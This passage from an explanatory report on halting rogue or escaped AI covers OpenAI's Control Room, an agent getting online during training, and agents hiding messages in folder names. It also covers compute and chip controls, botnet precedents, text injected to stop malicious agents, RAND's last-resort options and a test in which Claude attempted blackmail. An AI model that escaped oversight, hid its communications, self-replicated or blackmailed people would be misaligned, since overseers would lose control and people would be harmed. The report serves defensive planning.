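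US lawmakers are considering an AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in July 2026. It would require developers of particularly powerful systems to remain able to suspend or shut them down after certain incidents, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*. Such a law could ensure that a developer can withdraw its own model quickly, but it would not affect copies of the weights on other people's machines.

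### OpenAI's 30-minute rule and Control Room

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff let a test continue because they were not convinced they needed to stop it. The company has since made pausing the default. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Severe alerts reach staff at any hour, and OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds. In a letter to Congress on 2 September, it said it eventually wants its monitors to shut down the most serious cases by themselves.

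Even if everyone follows this procedure, an agent could keep working for about an hour. The agents in the July attack averaged about 160 actions an hour. In Air and colleagues' test of self-replication, an agent needed 30 to 60 minutes to start a new copy, so an agent might start one or two copies in that hour.

In September, an OpenAI model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that someone began to review the alert three minutes later. Under the 30-minute rule, staff should have paused the run within about 45 minutes of the breach. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the run lasted about two and a half hours. Staff had expected it to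 stop automatically, and when it didn't, they were confused about whether they should stop it. Better detection would have saved at most 18 minutes, since most of the delay came from the failed automatic stop and the confusion that followed.

OpenAI's answer was a central switch for its research computers, which it announced in November. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the steps:

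1. Each research job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier.
2. The job attaches this identifier whenever it asks the model for output.
3. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. When a person or a monitor orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier, and the software refuses the job's next request.

The shutdown does not depend on the agent obeying an instruction to stop, because the check happens outside its control. The 35-second delay occurs because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking every request separately. At the rate of the July attack, the agents would take one or two actions in 35 seconds, compared with about 400 in two and a half hours.

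Control Room stops the model, but the job's own code keeps running. If an agent has already written a program that copies files, someone may have to stop that program separately. Control Room also covers only jobs that go through it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system.

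If Control Room breaks down or comes under attack, models that depend on it stop producing output. This prevents an agent from escaping control by disabling the switch, but it also halts legitimate research whenever the switch fails. A research company can tolerate these interruptions more easily than a hospital that relies on a model to run its admissions.

A fast shutdown switch helps only if someone notices the activity. Axios reported that in a test of Anthropic's monitoring, 20 of 40 simulated attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitors caught only eight in all ten. The attacks were designed for the test, so the figures do not show how many ordinary incidents the monitors would miss, but they suggest that companies should not rely on monitoring alone to trigger a shutdown.

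### Cutting off rented compute

A cloud provider can stop a rented machine without knowing which model is running on it, so compute is the most useful point of control when someone runs an open-weight model on rented servers. The provider first has to learn which machines to stop, usually from a victim's records of the addresses involved.

If the copies are spread over several providers, the providers all need to act together. Suppose a swarm has 2,000 copies at each of five providers and can double in size every three days. Four providers stop their copies immediately, while the fifth waits three days for a court order. By then the remaining 2,000 copies could have become 4,000, and the new ones might be at companies that have not yet heard about the swarm. Providers could avoid much of this delay by agreeing in advance what evidence they will accept from one another and who may request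 an emergency suspension.

Hijacked machines are harder to deal with because the provider's customer is a victim and the machine may be doing important work. Disconnecting the machine from the internet does less damage than wiping it and preserves evidence. When OpenAI took its compromised package store offline in July, it kept the storage so that investigators could study it. A hijacked home computer has no cloud provider, so the network operator may be the only company that can act.

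### Chips that need a licence to run

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed that advanced AI chips work only with a valid "operating license". If an authority withheld the licence, the chip would stop, regardless of who owned the machine or which model it was running.

Such a licence could be a short digital message with an expiry date and the authority's signature. A protected part of the chip would check both before allowing the rest to run. A chip that received no new licence would stop when the old one expired, so the authority would not need to find the chip or send it a command, and an AI system could not keep it running by disconnecting it from the internet.

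The length of the licence determines how quickly this works. If licences last 30 days and expire at evenly spread times, the affected chips will run for another 15 days on average after the authority stops renewing their licences. With one-day licences, all the affected chips would stop within 24 hours, but a fault at the licensing authority lasting more than a day would then shut down every chip it licenses.

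The authority also needs to know which licences to refuse. If it knows only that a swarm is using chips somewhere in a region, it may have to stop all the chips there. The authority would become an attractive target, since anyone who stole its signing key could issue licences to a rogue system. Governments would have to trust that whoever controlled the licences would not use them to pressure other countries.

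Versions of this technology already exist, but the think tank considers them too easy to circumvent, as Axios explains. The think tank also wants countries with access to advanced chips to ensure that all such chips have the control. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, has also called for shutdown controls in hardware. In TechRadar's *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware*, he points out that safety software relies on the hardware being secure and on people being able to switch it off. The proposal would be most effective against large models that need thousands of new chips. Replacing older chips would take years, and a small model could run on household devices that need no licence.

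### What botnet takedowns achieved

Nobody has yet had to remove a swarm of AI agents from machines around the world. The closest precedent is taking down botnets, whose infected machines also belong to many owners in many countries.

| Botnet | Machines infected | What defenders did | What remained or returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker (from 2008) | Several million, with estimates as high as 15 million | Blocked the addresses where machines looked for orders | About 1.7 million in late 2011 and nearly 1 million in 2015 |
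| GameOver Zeus (2014) | 500,000 to 1 million | Misdirected the peer-to-peer network and blocked its backup addresses | Most machines were still infected six weeks later, and a new version had appeared |
| Emotet (2021) | More than 1.6 million over about nine months | Seized the command servers and sent out a program to remove the infection | The botnet returned after about ten months |

Machines infected with the Conficker worm at first generated 250 possible addresses a day, and the worm's creators needed to control only one address to send new orders. When defenders blocked these addresses, the creators released a version that generated 50,000 a day across more than 100 national domains. The Conficker Working Group had to persuade registries all over the world to block those as well. Owners still had to clean their machines, and researchers at Delft University of Technology later compared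 countries and found that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference.

GameOver Zeus stole banking passwords and had a peer-to-peer network from the start. Each infected machine kept a list of others and accepted updates to it from its neighbours. Police and security companies exploited this by feeding the machines false entries until the lists led only to servers that the defenders ran. At the same time, they blocked the addresses the machines would try if the network failed. Within six weeks, according to the US Justice Department, the criminals had lost control of nearly all the active machines, though owners had cleaned only about a third of them. The United States had charged the alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, but he remained free in Russia. By July, someone was spreading a new version that did not use the peer-to-peer network.

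Emotet had a more obvious centre, with several hundred command servers in different countries. In January 2021, police from eight countries jointly took control of these servers and redirected the infected machines to police servers. They then used the botnet's own update system to deliver a program that removed Emotet in April. In November, criminals began to rebuild Emotet by installing it on machines in another botnet, TrickBot. By March 2022, the security company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines, far fewer than before the takedown.

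These cases support preparing carefully and acting against all parts of a network at once. The GameOver Zeus operation would probably have failed if the defenders had left the backup addresses open, because the infected machines would have used them to get a new list of neighbours. Machines in a network without a central server can also share a weakness, which in this case was a rule they all followed. Defenders have had much less success in preventing a network's return when its authors are free or have access to another network.

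An AI system that can adapt would be harder to handle than a botnet. Botnet programs look for orders in ways fixed by their code, so defenders who study the code can predict where a machine will look next. AI agents can invent another method. The OpenAI agents first left messages for one another in text files, but in the rebuilt package store they put them in folder names. Defenders who captured one channel of an adaptable swarm would have to keep watching for others.

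An infected machine in an ordinary botnet does little new harm once it stops receiving orders, which is why the Conficker machines could stay infected for years without causing a catastrophe. But an AI agent with its own copy of a model can decide for itself what to do next, so it could keep breaking into nearby machines after defenders had cut it off from the other agents.

### Stopping agents with text they read

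The police could send a removal program to Emotet's machines because they controlled its command servers. A defender facing someone else's AI agent has no such access, but can control some of what the agent reads. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) tested whether text on a web page can make a malicious agent stop. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, contains 550 harmful requests across eight kinds of task, including collecting personal data, harassment and scanning websites for weaknesses.

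The researchers tried four kinds of text. The first was a command written to look like an instruction from the agent's developer. The second, AutoGuard, came from an automated search for wording that leads a model to conclude that its task is illegitimate. The third was a legal warning that cited computer-crime laws, and the fourth was a string of characters that a mathematical search had selected for its effect on a different model. Each text appeared on the second page the agent visited, so every agent that had not already refused the task would read it.

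The table shows how often the text stopped an agent before it did anything harmful, excluding agents that refused on their own. The last column gives the share of harmless tasks that an agent running on GPT-5.2 still completed.

| Text on the page | Malicious agents stopped, average of all set-ups | Stopped when the model had no safety training | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 79% |
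| Disguised command | 46% | 36% | 1% |
| AutoGuard | 47% | 39% | 22% |
| Legal warning | 23% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Optimised characters | 4% | 0% | 48% |

A model stripped of its safety training almost never obeyed the legal warning, but the disguised command and AutoGuard still stopped it more than a third of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that a stripped model is no longer reluctant to follow users' harmful requests but still tends to obey text that looks like a developer's instruction. The success rate also varied widely between models, averaging 46 per cent over the four texts for GPT-5.2 and 9 per cent for Gemma4. Telling an agent beforehand to ignore such signals reduced the rate to 16 per cent for AutoGuard and 8 per cent for the disguised command.

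These figures come from a single run of each test and probably overstate how well AutoGuard would work outside the laboratory, where an agent may never visit a page with the text. Repeated exposure could help, but an agent that ignored the text once would probably ignore it again. If AutoGuard instead had an independent 39 per cent chance of working on each page, about 92 per cent of agents would stop within five pages. Whoever launched an agent could also restart it after it stopped.

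The damage to harmless agents limits how widely anyone could use this method. Lee and colleagues propose that website owners put the text only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments, account settings or large data downloads. That would protect some valuable targets while keeping the damage to harmless agents tolerable, but it would not remove any copies of the AI system from the machines they run on.

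### How quickly a swarm can grow back

A takedown that removes almost every copy may still achieve little if the survivors can multiply. Suppose a swarm has 10,000 copies and doubles every three days. Defenders remove 99 per cent in one operation, which leaves 100. To return to 10,000, the survivors have to multiply by 100:

time to recover = 3 days × log₂(100) ≈ 20 days

Removing 99.99 per cent would leave one copy, which could restore the swarm in 40 days. A large takedown therefore gives defenders time, which they have to use to make further growth difficult.

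A swarm that doubles in three days grows by a factor of 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26 each day. It shrinks only if defenders remove a share r of the copies each day such that:

1.26 × (1 − r) < 1, which means r > about 21 per cent

The table shows what would happen to the 100 survivors at different rates of removal.

| Share removed each day | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 copies after 20 days |
| 10% | 10,000 copies after about 37 days |
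| 21% | About 100 copies indefinitely |
| 30% | About one copy after 37 days |
| 50% | About one copy after 10 days |

The initial takedown does not change the 21 per cent threshold, which depends only on how fast the swarm grows. If the swarm doubled every day, defenders would have to remove more than half the copies daily. Defenders who cannot find copies any faster can still win by repairing the weaknesses the swarm exploits, which leaves it fewer places to spread. Repairs could slow its growth to one doubling every six days, which would lower the threshold to about 11 per cent.

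Nobody knows how fast a real swarm would double, and growth would slow as suitable machines became scarce. The calculation also understates how hard the last copies would be to remove, because it assumes that defenders find the same share of copies every day, when they are likely to find the most conspicuous ones first. Conficker's history suggests that the last infected machines may belong to owners who never notice the infection or do not care.

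### Containment, neutralisation and the final check

Gruetzemacher offers a framework for deciding how strongly to contain an AI system that is already outside human control. He uses "containment" to mean cutting off the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity that the system needs to survive and act. He divides containment measures into three classes.

| Class | Typical measures |
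|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems, affecting at most one data centre |
| 1 | Shutting down groups of data centres or parts of networks, and disabling robots |
| 2 | Shutting down power or industrial production, at catastrophic cost to the public |

Most of the narrower controls, from stopping a session to withdrawing a model, belong in Class 0 if the developer can use them without outside help. Gruetzemacher expects few intermediate cases between this class and the next. A system that one data centre cannot contain has probably spread to many, so a government would have to prepare for a large shutdown instead of closing two or three more sites. He thinks the best opportunity to shut a system down comes just after it escapes, while it still depends on machines that defenders can identify. Later it may have moved to household devices that a Class 1 measure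 would not reach.

He also separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI system works against human control, from accidental ones, in which systems interact too fast for people to manage. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers that disconnect systems automatically and allow a quick restart, like those stock exchanges use when prices fall too fast. A circuit breaker should disconnect the system if the breaker itself fails, and Control Room follows this principle. Against an adversary, he recommends increasingly severe measures, each of which stays in force until defenders verify that the threat is gone.

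This distinction is useful for planning but may be hard to apply in an emergency. The agents in the July attack deliberately got past OpenAI's controls, but they did so to complete their tests and showed no sign of trying to gain lasting independence. The framework doesn't cover how to detect and verify an incident, although the right response depends on the kind of incident. When responders are unsure, restarting quickly is riskier than waiting if a small surviving group could rebuild the whole swarm.

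OpenAI's second clean-up, which began on 20 July, shows what it takes to shut down such a system thoroughly. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They blocked the test from running and initially cut off every research job's access to outside networks. They also began to rebuild the affected machines, database and storage from scratch. Even then, a stray version of the model family kept running until 29 July.

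For machines that have to return to service, Gruetzemacher suggests a safe mode, in which they run with limited functions while staff examine them. The hardest part is showing that nothing remains. Suppose a million machines might hold a copy, and inspectors check 10,000 of them at random and find none. Statistically, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in every 10,000 machines are infected:

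3 ÷ 10,000 × 1,000,000 = 300 machines

That still allows for 300 copies, enough to restore a swarm of 10,000 in about 15 days at the growth rate used above. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single remaining copy, the inspectors would have to check 950,000 machines with a test that never missed a copy.

Defenders can learn more by lifting restrictions in stages. If 100 active copies are spread evenly across a network, reconnecting 5 per cent of it would expose at least one of them more than 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^100). Defenders could then stop before reconnecting the rest. But this works only if the copies become active as soon as they can. A system that waits for news of a full reopening, like the one Gruetzemacher imagines, would go undetected.

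While the restrictions last, defenders can replace passwords and keys, repair the weaknesses that the system used and delete the programs it left behind. If a dormant copy became active later, its old credentials would no longer work and it could enter fewer machines. Gruetzemacher considers replacing all the affected computers and network equipment the surest way to remove the threat, apart from leaving the restrictions in place permanently. He doubts that governments would choose either unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. They could more easily keep the restrictions on powerful AI chips for longer than those on ordinary computers, and a large model that survived would need such chips to run at a useful speed.

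## Last-resort measures with global reach

If an AI system has copied itself to machines on every continent, defenders may be unable to find the copies one by one. RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that might affect all the machines at once, whoever owns them: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI programs to attack the rogue system. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*, Vermeer remarks that people offer such "wild options" as viable possibilities.

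### The case the measures are meant for

Vermeer assumes the AI has spread worldwide, or soon will, and that the authorities expect it to cause an imminent catastrophe for humanity and the US government. He also assumes it can act in the physical world as well as online, and can survive without people to maintain its hardware. He looks for measures the United States could carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. These criteria exclude cutting the power to individual data centres and other ordinary ways to shut down a system. He also leaves out microwave weapons and missile strikes on power stations, because they would be hard to extend to the whole world.

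According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a shutdown works only if people can identify the dangerous activity in time, locate it and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. In Vermeer's scenario, defenders can no longer locate every copy, so they have to consider measures that do enormous harm to everyone else.

Experts disagree about whether an AI could get that far. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, argues in an Associated Press report carried by Gulf News that an AI could move to a cloud provider's hardware. Its developer could not then switch it off, and whoever was paying for the hardware might not know it was there. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University responds to the larger fear that an AI could seize the whole internet. He argues that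 an attacker has no single system to compromise, because the internet joins billions of devices through equipment from many manufacturers, running different operating systems. Aguirre's argument makes a small escape plausible, but Misra's gives good reason to doubt that it would grow into the case Vermeer assumes.

### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the ground releases radiation that knocks electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field deflects these electrons, and their motion produces a powerful electromagnetic pulse. The pulse induces a voltage in any wire it reaches. Vermeer concentrates on the first and fastest part of the pulse, which is the most dangerous to electronics. Its strength can reach about 50,000 volts per metre, and above a certain size a larger bomb adds little. In a wire one centimetre long, that gives:

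50,000 volts per metre × 0.01 metres = 500 volts

This could permanently damage small components, and longer cables pick up more of the pulse.

A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse's field about tenfold, which would cut the 500 volts to 50. Concrete and masonry give less protection, but still a significant amount. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity. Data centres, the most likely targets, may therefore survive better than the power grid, which has long-distance lines that a slower part of the pulse can damage. If the grid failed, the AI would lose much of its electricity, but so would hospitals and water systems.

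In July 1962, the United States detonated a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 km above the Pacific in the Starfish Prime test. The electromagnetic pulse put out some 300 streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away, but most electrical equipment there kept working. Modern chips are more easily damaged than the equipment of 1962, so the test is a poor guide to what a pulse would do today. Vermeer thinks nobody could find out without detonating another bomb.

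To reach full strength on the ground, the explosion generally has to take place less than 100 km up. The pulse can then affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 directly underneath receive over three-quarters of its peak strength. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States at that level. For a tenth of the world's land, the number is:

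10% × 150 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 detonations

Covering all land would take about 1,500 warheads, or 40 per cent of the 3,748 that the US government counted in its stockpile in 2023. The detonations would have to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them. Nobody knows how long the recovery takes, and the AI could use that time to prepare. The estimate of 1,500 is rough because Vermeer derived the area each warhead would cover from his reading of a graph in a 2010 engineering report.

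A government would need far fewer weapons if the AI ran only in data centres at known locations, but it could then usually cut their power instead, with much less harm. The pulse has a clear advantage only when the locations are unknown, which is also when the government would need the most weapons.

Other countries would see the explosions as the start of a nuclear attack, and the pulses would be destroying their infrastructure. They might retaliate with nuclear weapons, and Vermeer warns that even US partners might do so. The United States could warn China through the planned US–China incident channel, but a warning alone is unlikely to persuade any government to accept nuclear explosions overhead. If the United States sought other governments' consent first, it would need time and shared evidence, so it could no longer act alone and at short notice.

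The pulse must also do more harm to the AI than to the people fighting it. If the AI has shielded robots or can restore itself from backups, the attack would mainly deprive humans of their computers and electricity. Vermeer considers the measure viable only if the pulse would disable enough electronics, the United States has enough suitable weapons, the AI would lose more than humanity, and nuclear powers would not strike back. He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions hold.

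### Shutting down the internet

The goal of a shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and from coordinating its existing copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do this, which a government could combine.

| Method | Whose cooperation or control it requires | How an AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that guide traffic | Nearly all of the largest network providers, most of them probably outside the United States | Set up routes through smaller or private networks |
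| Disable the domain name system | 12 organisations, nine of them with headquarters in the United States | Use numerical addresses |
| Disconnect cables and exchange points | Thousands of workers at hundreds of sites | Use satellites, private cables and connections within countries |

The internet consists of many separately run networks. Each uses the border gateway protocol to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. If a network withdraws these announcements, other networks can no longer route data to it. Egypt's government used this method in January 2011. Routes to nearly all Egyptian networks disappeared within about half an hour, and most people were offline for five days.

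Egypt could do this because a few providers carried most of its traffic. A worldwide shutdown would need nearly all the largest providers to act together, and automatic monitoring might reverse the changes. Some networks check route announcements against digital certificates, which ultimately depend on five regional registries. Revoking the certificates could make networks unreachable without their owners' consent, but only where other networks enforce the checks. Few networks seem ready to enforce the strictest version of these checks. In a 2022 survey of participants in a routing-security scheme, only 15 per cent had reviewed or tested it.

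The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Vermeer thinks it may be the more practical target, because only three of the organisations that run its main servers are based outside the United States, and those are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. But the operators run nearly 2,000 copies of these servers around the world. Many other computers store recent answers, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. An AI could save the numerical addresses it needed. People depend on names far more than an AI would, so the measure might hinder the defenders more than the AI.

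Physical disconnection would be harder for an AI to get round, but also much harder to carry out. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 sites, and companies operate or plan more than 600 undersea cables. But traffic is unevenly spread, and Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and some key groups of cables would disrupt a significant majority of it. He considers complete disconnection infeasible.

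A partial disconnection would hinder copying much more than coordination. A 1.05 TB file of weights takes only a few hours to send over a fast line, but over a one-megabit connection it would take:

8.4 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 8.4 million seconds ≈ 97 days

A 3,000-character written instruction would still arrive in a fraction of a second, so copies already in place could keep working together. A satellite link of 100 megabits per second could move the whole file in about a day.

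Without the internet, people would also struggle to coordinate their response. Banks, industrial controls, emergency services and armed forces all depend on the internet, and technicians use it to repair machines remotely. Even a complete shutdown would not delete any copies of the AI. A shutdown would be worth the harm only if the AI could not communicate some other way and the defenders had separate communications, a way to remove the copies and a plan for keeping essential services running in the meantime.

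### Sending AI against the rogue system

Vermeer thinks specialised AI programs are more likely to work than the other two measures, but nobody has built them. He describes two designs.

"Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would spread from machine to machine and use up each machine's computing power on pointless calculations. Large models are vulnerable to this because they need so much memory. A compressed model of a trillion parameters leaves only about 115 GB of fast memory free on an eight-chip server, so it could not load if the vermin had occupied more than that. But a rogue AI that controlled the machine could try to delete the vermin, so they would have to modify themselves to avoid deletion.

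The vermin's ability to modify themselves could also put them beyond human control, since later versions might lose or disable their off switch. A working off switch could be a weakness, because the rogue AI might find and use it. Vermeer therefore treats the switch as desirable but optional. A government that left it out would risk the vermin continuing to occupy the world's computers after the rogue AI was gone.

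The other design, "hunter/killer AI", would break into infected machines and delete the rogue system. An important advantage is that its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. But it might need as much independence as its opponent to win, and Vermeer suspects that a hunter independent enough to succeed may be too independent for humans to control reliably. If it escaped, defenders would face a second rogue system that was good at breaking into computers and had better hardware than the first.

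A hunter could do serious damage even while following its instructions. In August 2003, someone released Welchia, a self-spreading program that entered Windows computers through a flaw also used by Blaster, another such program. Welchia deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its search for more computers overloaded networks, disrupting Air Canada's check-in system and the US Navy's intranet. The police who removed Emotet in 2021 took a much safer approach. They sent a fixed program only to infected machines, through servers they already controlled.

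A hunter would also have to distinguish rogue copies from legitimate ones. Suppose a million machines run an open-weight model legitimately and 1,000 run rogue copies. A hunter that mistook 1 per cent of the legitimate copies for rogue ones would delete 10,000 of them, ten for every rogue copy. Releasing a hunter would make sense only if it could find rogue copies faster than the rogue AI made them, if it deleted few legitimate copies, and if its makers had good evidence that they could stop the hunter.

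### Combining the measures

Vermeer suggests that a government might first release AI tools to hunt a rogue AI, then restrict the internet, and use electromagnetic pulses only if all else failed. But an internet shutdown would cut the tools off from the data centres that give them their advantage, and a pulse might destroy those data centres. The tools would need to finish most of their work before the shutdown, or run entirely on the machines they entered.

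These measures are most likely to succeed against a fairly limited AI, such as one that cannot find other machines without domain names. But an AI that limited would rarely be dangerous enough to justify them. This problem is less severe for AI tools, because they might do less collateral damage.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be a reliable solution. He wants governments to plan together beforehand so that many countries can act quickly within their own borders, but he considers preventing such a crisis most important. He calls his analysis preliminary, and he did not compare ways to prevent a crisis. The analysis is a strong argument against relying on these three measures, but weaker evidence that no better measure exists.

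*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down an AI as relatively straightforward if the system is confined to data centres, and treats copies on consumer hardware or a botnet as the more pessimistic case. It recommends that governments track the location and use of AI chips and limit the spread of dangerous systems. These steps would help defenders act while they can still find the hardware.

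### Whether physical limits can protect particular systems

Protecting a particular system may be more feasible than removing an AI from the whole world. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even an AI far more intelligent than any human could not escape the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers might be able to build safeguards based on those limits. They present this as a hypothesis and do not claim that any defence would be perfect.

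In their example, two people, Alice and Bob, exchange messages that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. Alice and Bob add more protection as they assume AIvan is more capable. They move their keys offline, block stray radio signals with metal shielding and use encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Their final safeguard is a one-time pad, a single-use random key as long as the message.

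Greater intelligence does not help an eavesdropper break a one-time pad. Suppose Alice encrypts a five-letter word by shifting each letter by a separate random amount, and AIvan intercepts the result. One key would turn the intercepted text into START and another into ABORT, and every key is equally likely, so AIvan can learn only the word's length. Ordinary encryption offers less certain protection. A computer that tried 10^30 keys a second would need about 2 × 10^39 years, on average, to find a 256-bit key, but nobody has proved that there is no quicker method.

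AIvan could still try to persuade or deceive a person into giving up the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater therefore suggest requiring several people to approve sensitive actions. If an AI has an independent 10 per cent chance of persuading each of five people, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of persuading them all, and anyone who refuses may report the attempt. An AI that tried this at 10,000 organisations would have about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at one or more of them. Its chances would be much higher if one trick, such as imitating the director's voice, worked on all five people.

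*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomes the idea because such safeguards would work against any AI, including an open-weight model in criminal hands. But it objects that humans have already defeated many of the proposed safeguards. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached Iranian nuclear equipment that had no connection to outside networks. It also doubts that governments could protect every weapon, water system and power station before a rapidly improving AI became dangerous, and points out that cryptography would not stop weapons based on new science.

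The Stuxnet case shows that physically separating networks can fail as a safeguard even when no signal can cross the gap, because people can carry a program across on portable drives. An organisation that relies on physical separation therefore also has to control what its staff and suppliers bring in, every day for years.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, accepts that a superintelligent system would still be bound by the limits of physics and computation, but expects its abilities to go far beyond today's. A limit protects people only if an attack would have to exceed it. For example, no computer can send signals faster than light, but an attacker can hack a power station without doing so.

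Limiting bandwidth is more useful in some cases. The reply objects that an AI may need very little of it, which is true for a message that deceives a guard or directs other copies, but stealing a large model's weights takes much more. If a developer allowed only one megabit per second to leave the building that held a 1.05 TB model, a thief would need about 97 days to copy the file, or about seven weeks if it were first compressed to half the size. Such a limit would suit an unreleased research model better than one with millions of customers, because sending their answers would need a much faster connection.

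## When harm comes from many AI systems and none is an adversary

Serious harm can arise when many automated systems react to one another, even if each does roughly what its owner asked. Tracing an attack and shutting down its source both assume that some system is misbehaving, but in these cases investigators may examine every system and find none worth stopping. The best-documented example comes from the stock market and predates today's AI.

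### The 2010 Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices had been falling for most of the day because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. the fund manager Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500 share index, so an investor who owns shares can sell E-Minis to protect against a fall. The program was set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

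Many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. They soon tried to resell the contracts, largely to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume that set the pace of Waddell & Reed's program. If volume rose from 20,000 to 60,000 contracts a minute, for example, the program's target would rise from 1,800 to 5,400, even if no new buyers had arrived.

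The E-Mini fell 3 per cent in four minutes, and programs trading in both markets spread the fall to shares. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies dropped about 600 points in five minutes, leaving it nearly 1,000 points, or 9 per cent, down on the day. About $1 trillion of market value temporarily disappeared.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased and prices began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The market recovered without anyone stopping Waddell & Reed's program, which kept selling until 2:51.

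The pause did not cover individual shares. Many high-frequency firms had withdrawn from the market, and the only bids available for some sell orders were one-cent placeholders. Most prices were back to sensible levels by 3 p.m., and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

The staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), took almost five months to publish their explanation of the crash, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). According to the New York Times's summary, quoted in Drum (2010), the report attributed the crash to one firm's abrupt attempt to protect its investments and found no market manipulation. The Chicago exchange objected that this firm had made less than 5 per cent of the sales in the worst three and a half minutes.

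In 2015 the US Justice Department charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. He had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel, which made other traders think prices were about to fall. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission concluded that he was "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance between buyers and sellers. Sarao later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing false orders, but his plea did not establish how much of the 2010 flash crash he caused.

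These explanations are partly compatible, since a large sale and false orders could both have pushed prices down in a market that buyers were already leaving. The economists Gao and Mizrach found breakdowns in American share trading in every year from 1993 to 2011, which suggests the market was fragile with or without Sarao and Waddell & Reed.

The pause worked without anyone resolving this dispute because it responded to the trading, regardless of who was behind it. Prices might have recovered anyway, but they began recovering so soon after the pause that it probably helped.

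### Agents that interact badly

In *Before It's Too Late*, an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva cite the Flash Crash as a precedent for what AI agents might do. They put its cost at about $1 trillion, which overstates the lasting damage because most of that value soon returned. The damage from an accident in a laboratory or a power grid might be harder to reverse.

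In a 2025 report on multi-agent risks, Lewis Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, and agents with incompatible goals may come into conflict. Agents may also collude against people's interests, for example if competing shops' pricing programs learn to keep prices high.

Boulanin and colleagues give examples of the first two. Several agents running an experiment with dangerous germs might misunderstand which of them is responsible for a safety step and release the germs by accident. In their example of conflict, one state's agent tries to break into networks that another state's agent defends. The attacking agent learns that aggressive methods work better, and the defending agent learns to strike back. Each then has a reason to become more aggressive, and the exchange could end in damage that neither state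 ordered.

Groups of AI systems can also develop behaviour that nobody designed. Boulanin and colleagues mention an experiment in which a population of language models settled on shared social conventions without central coordination. The experiment is good evidence that unplanned group behaviour can occur, but a shared convention need not be harmful. They also cite a test in which Claude attempted blackmail, which is much weaker evidence about interaction because it involved a single agent.

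In December 2025, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues argued that general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents instead of a single model. Companies would build agents that are each good at a few tasks, and those agents would learn to find and hire one another. An agent with a difficult job could divide it among specialists, so the network could do work that none of its members could do alone. For example, one agent might design a toxic chemical, another order the ingredients and a third operate the laboratory equipment. A developer who tested only the third agent would learn that it could run laboratory equipment, but not what the three could do together. Tomašev and colleagues proposed that agents deal with one another inside controlled markets, with audits and records of each agent's past conduct.

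### Slow loss of control

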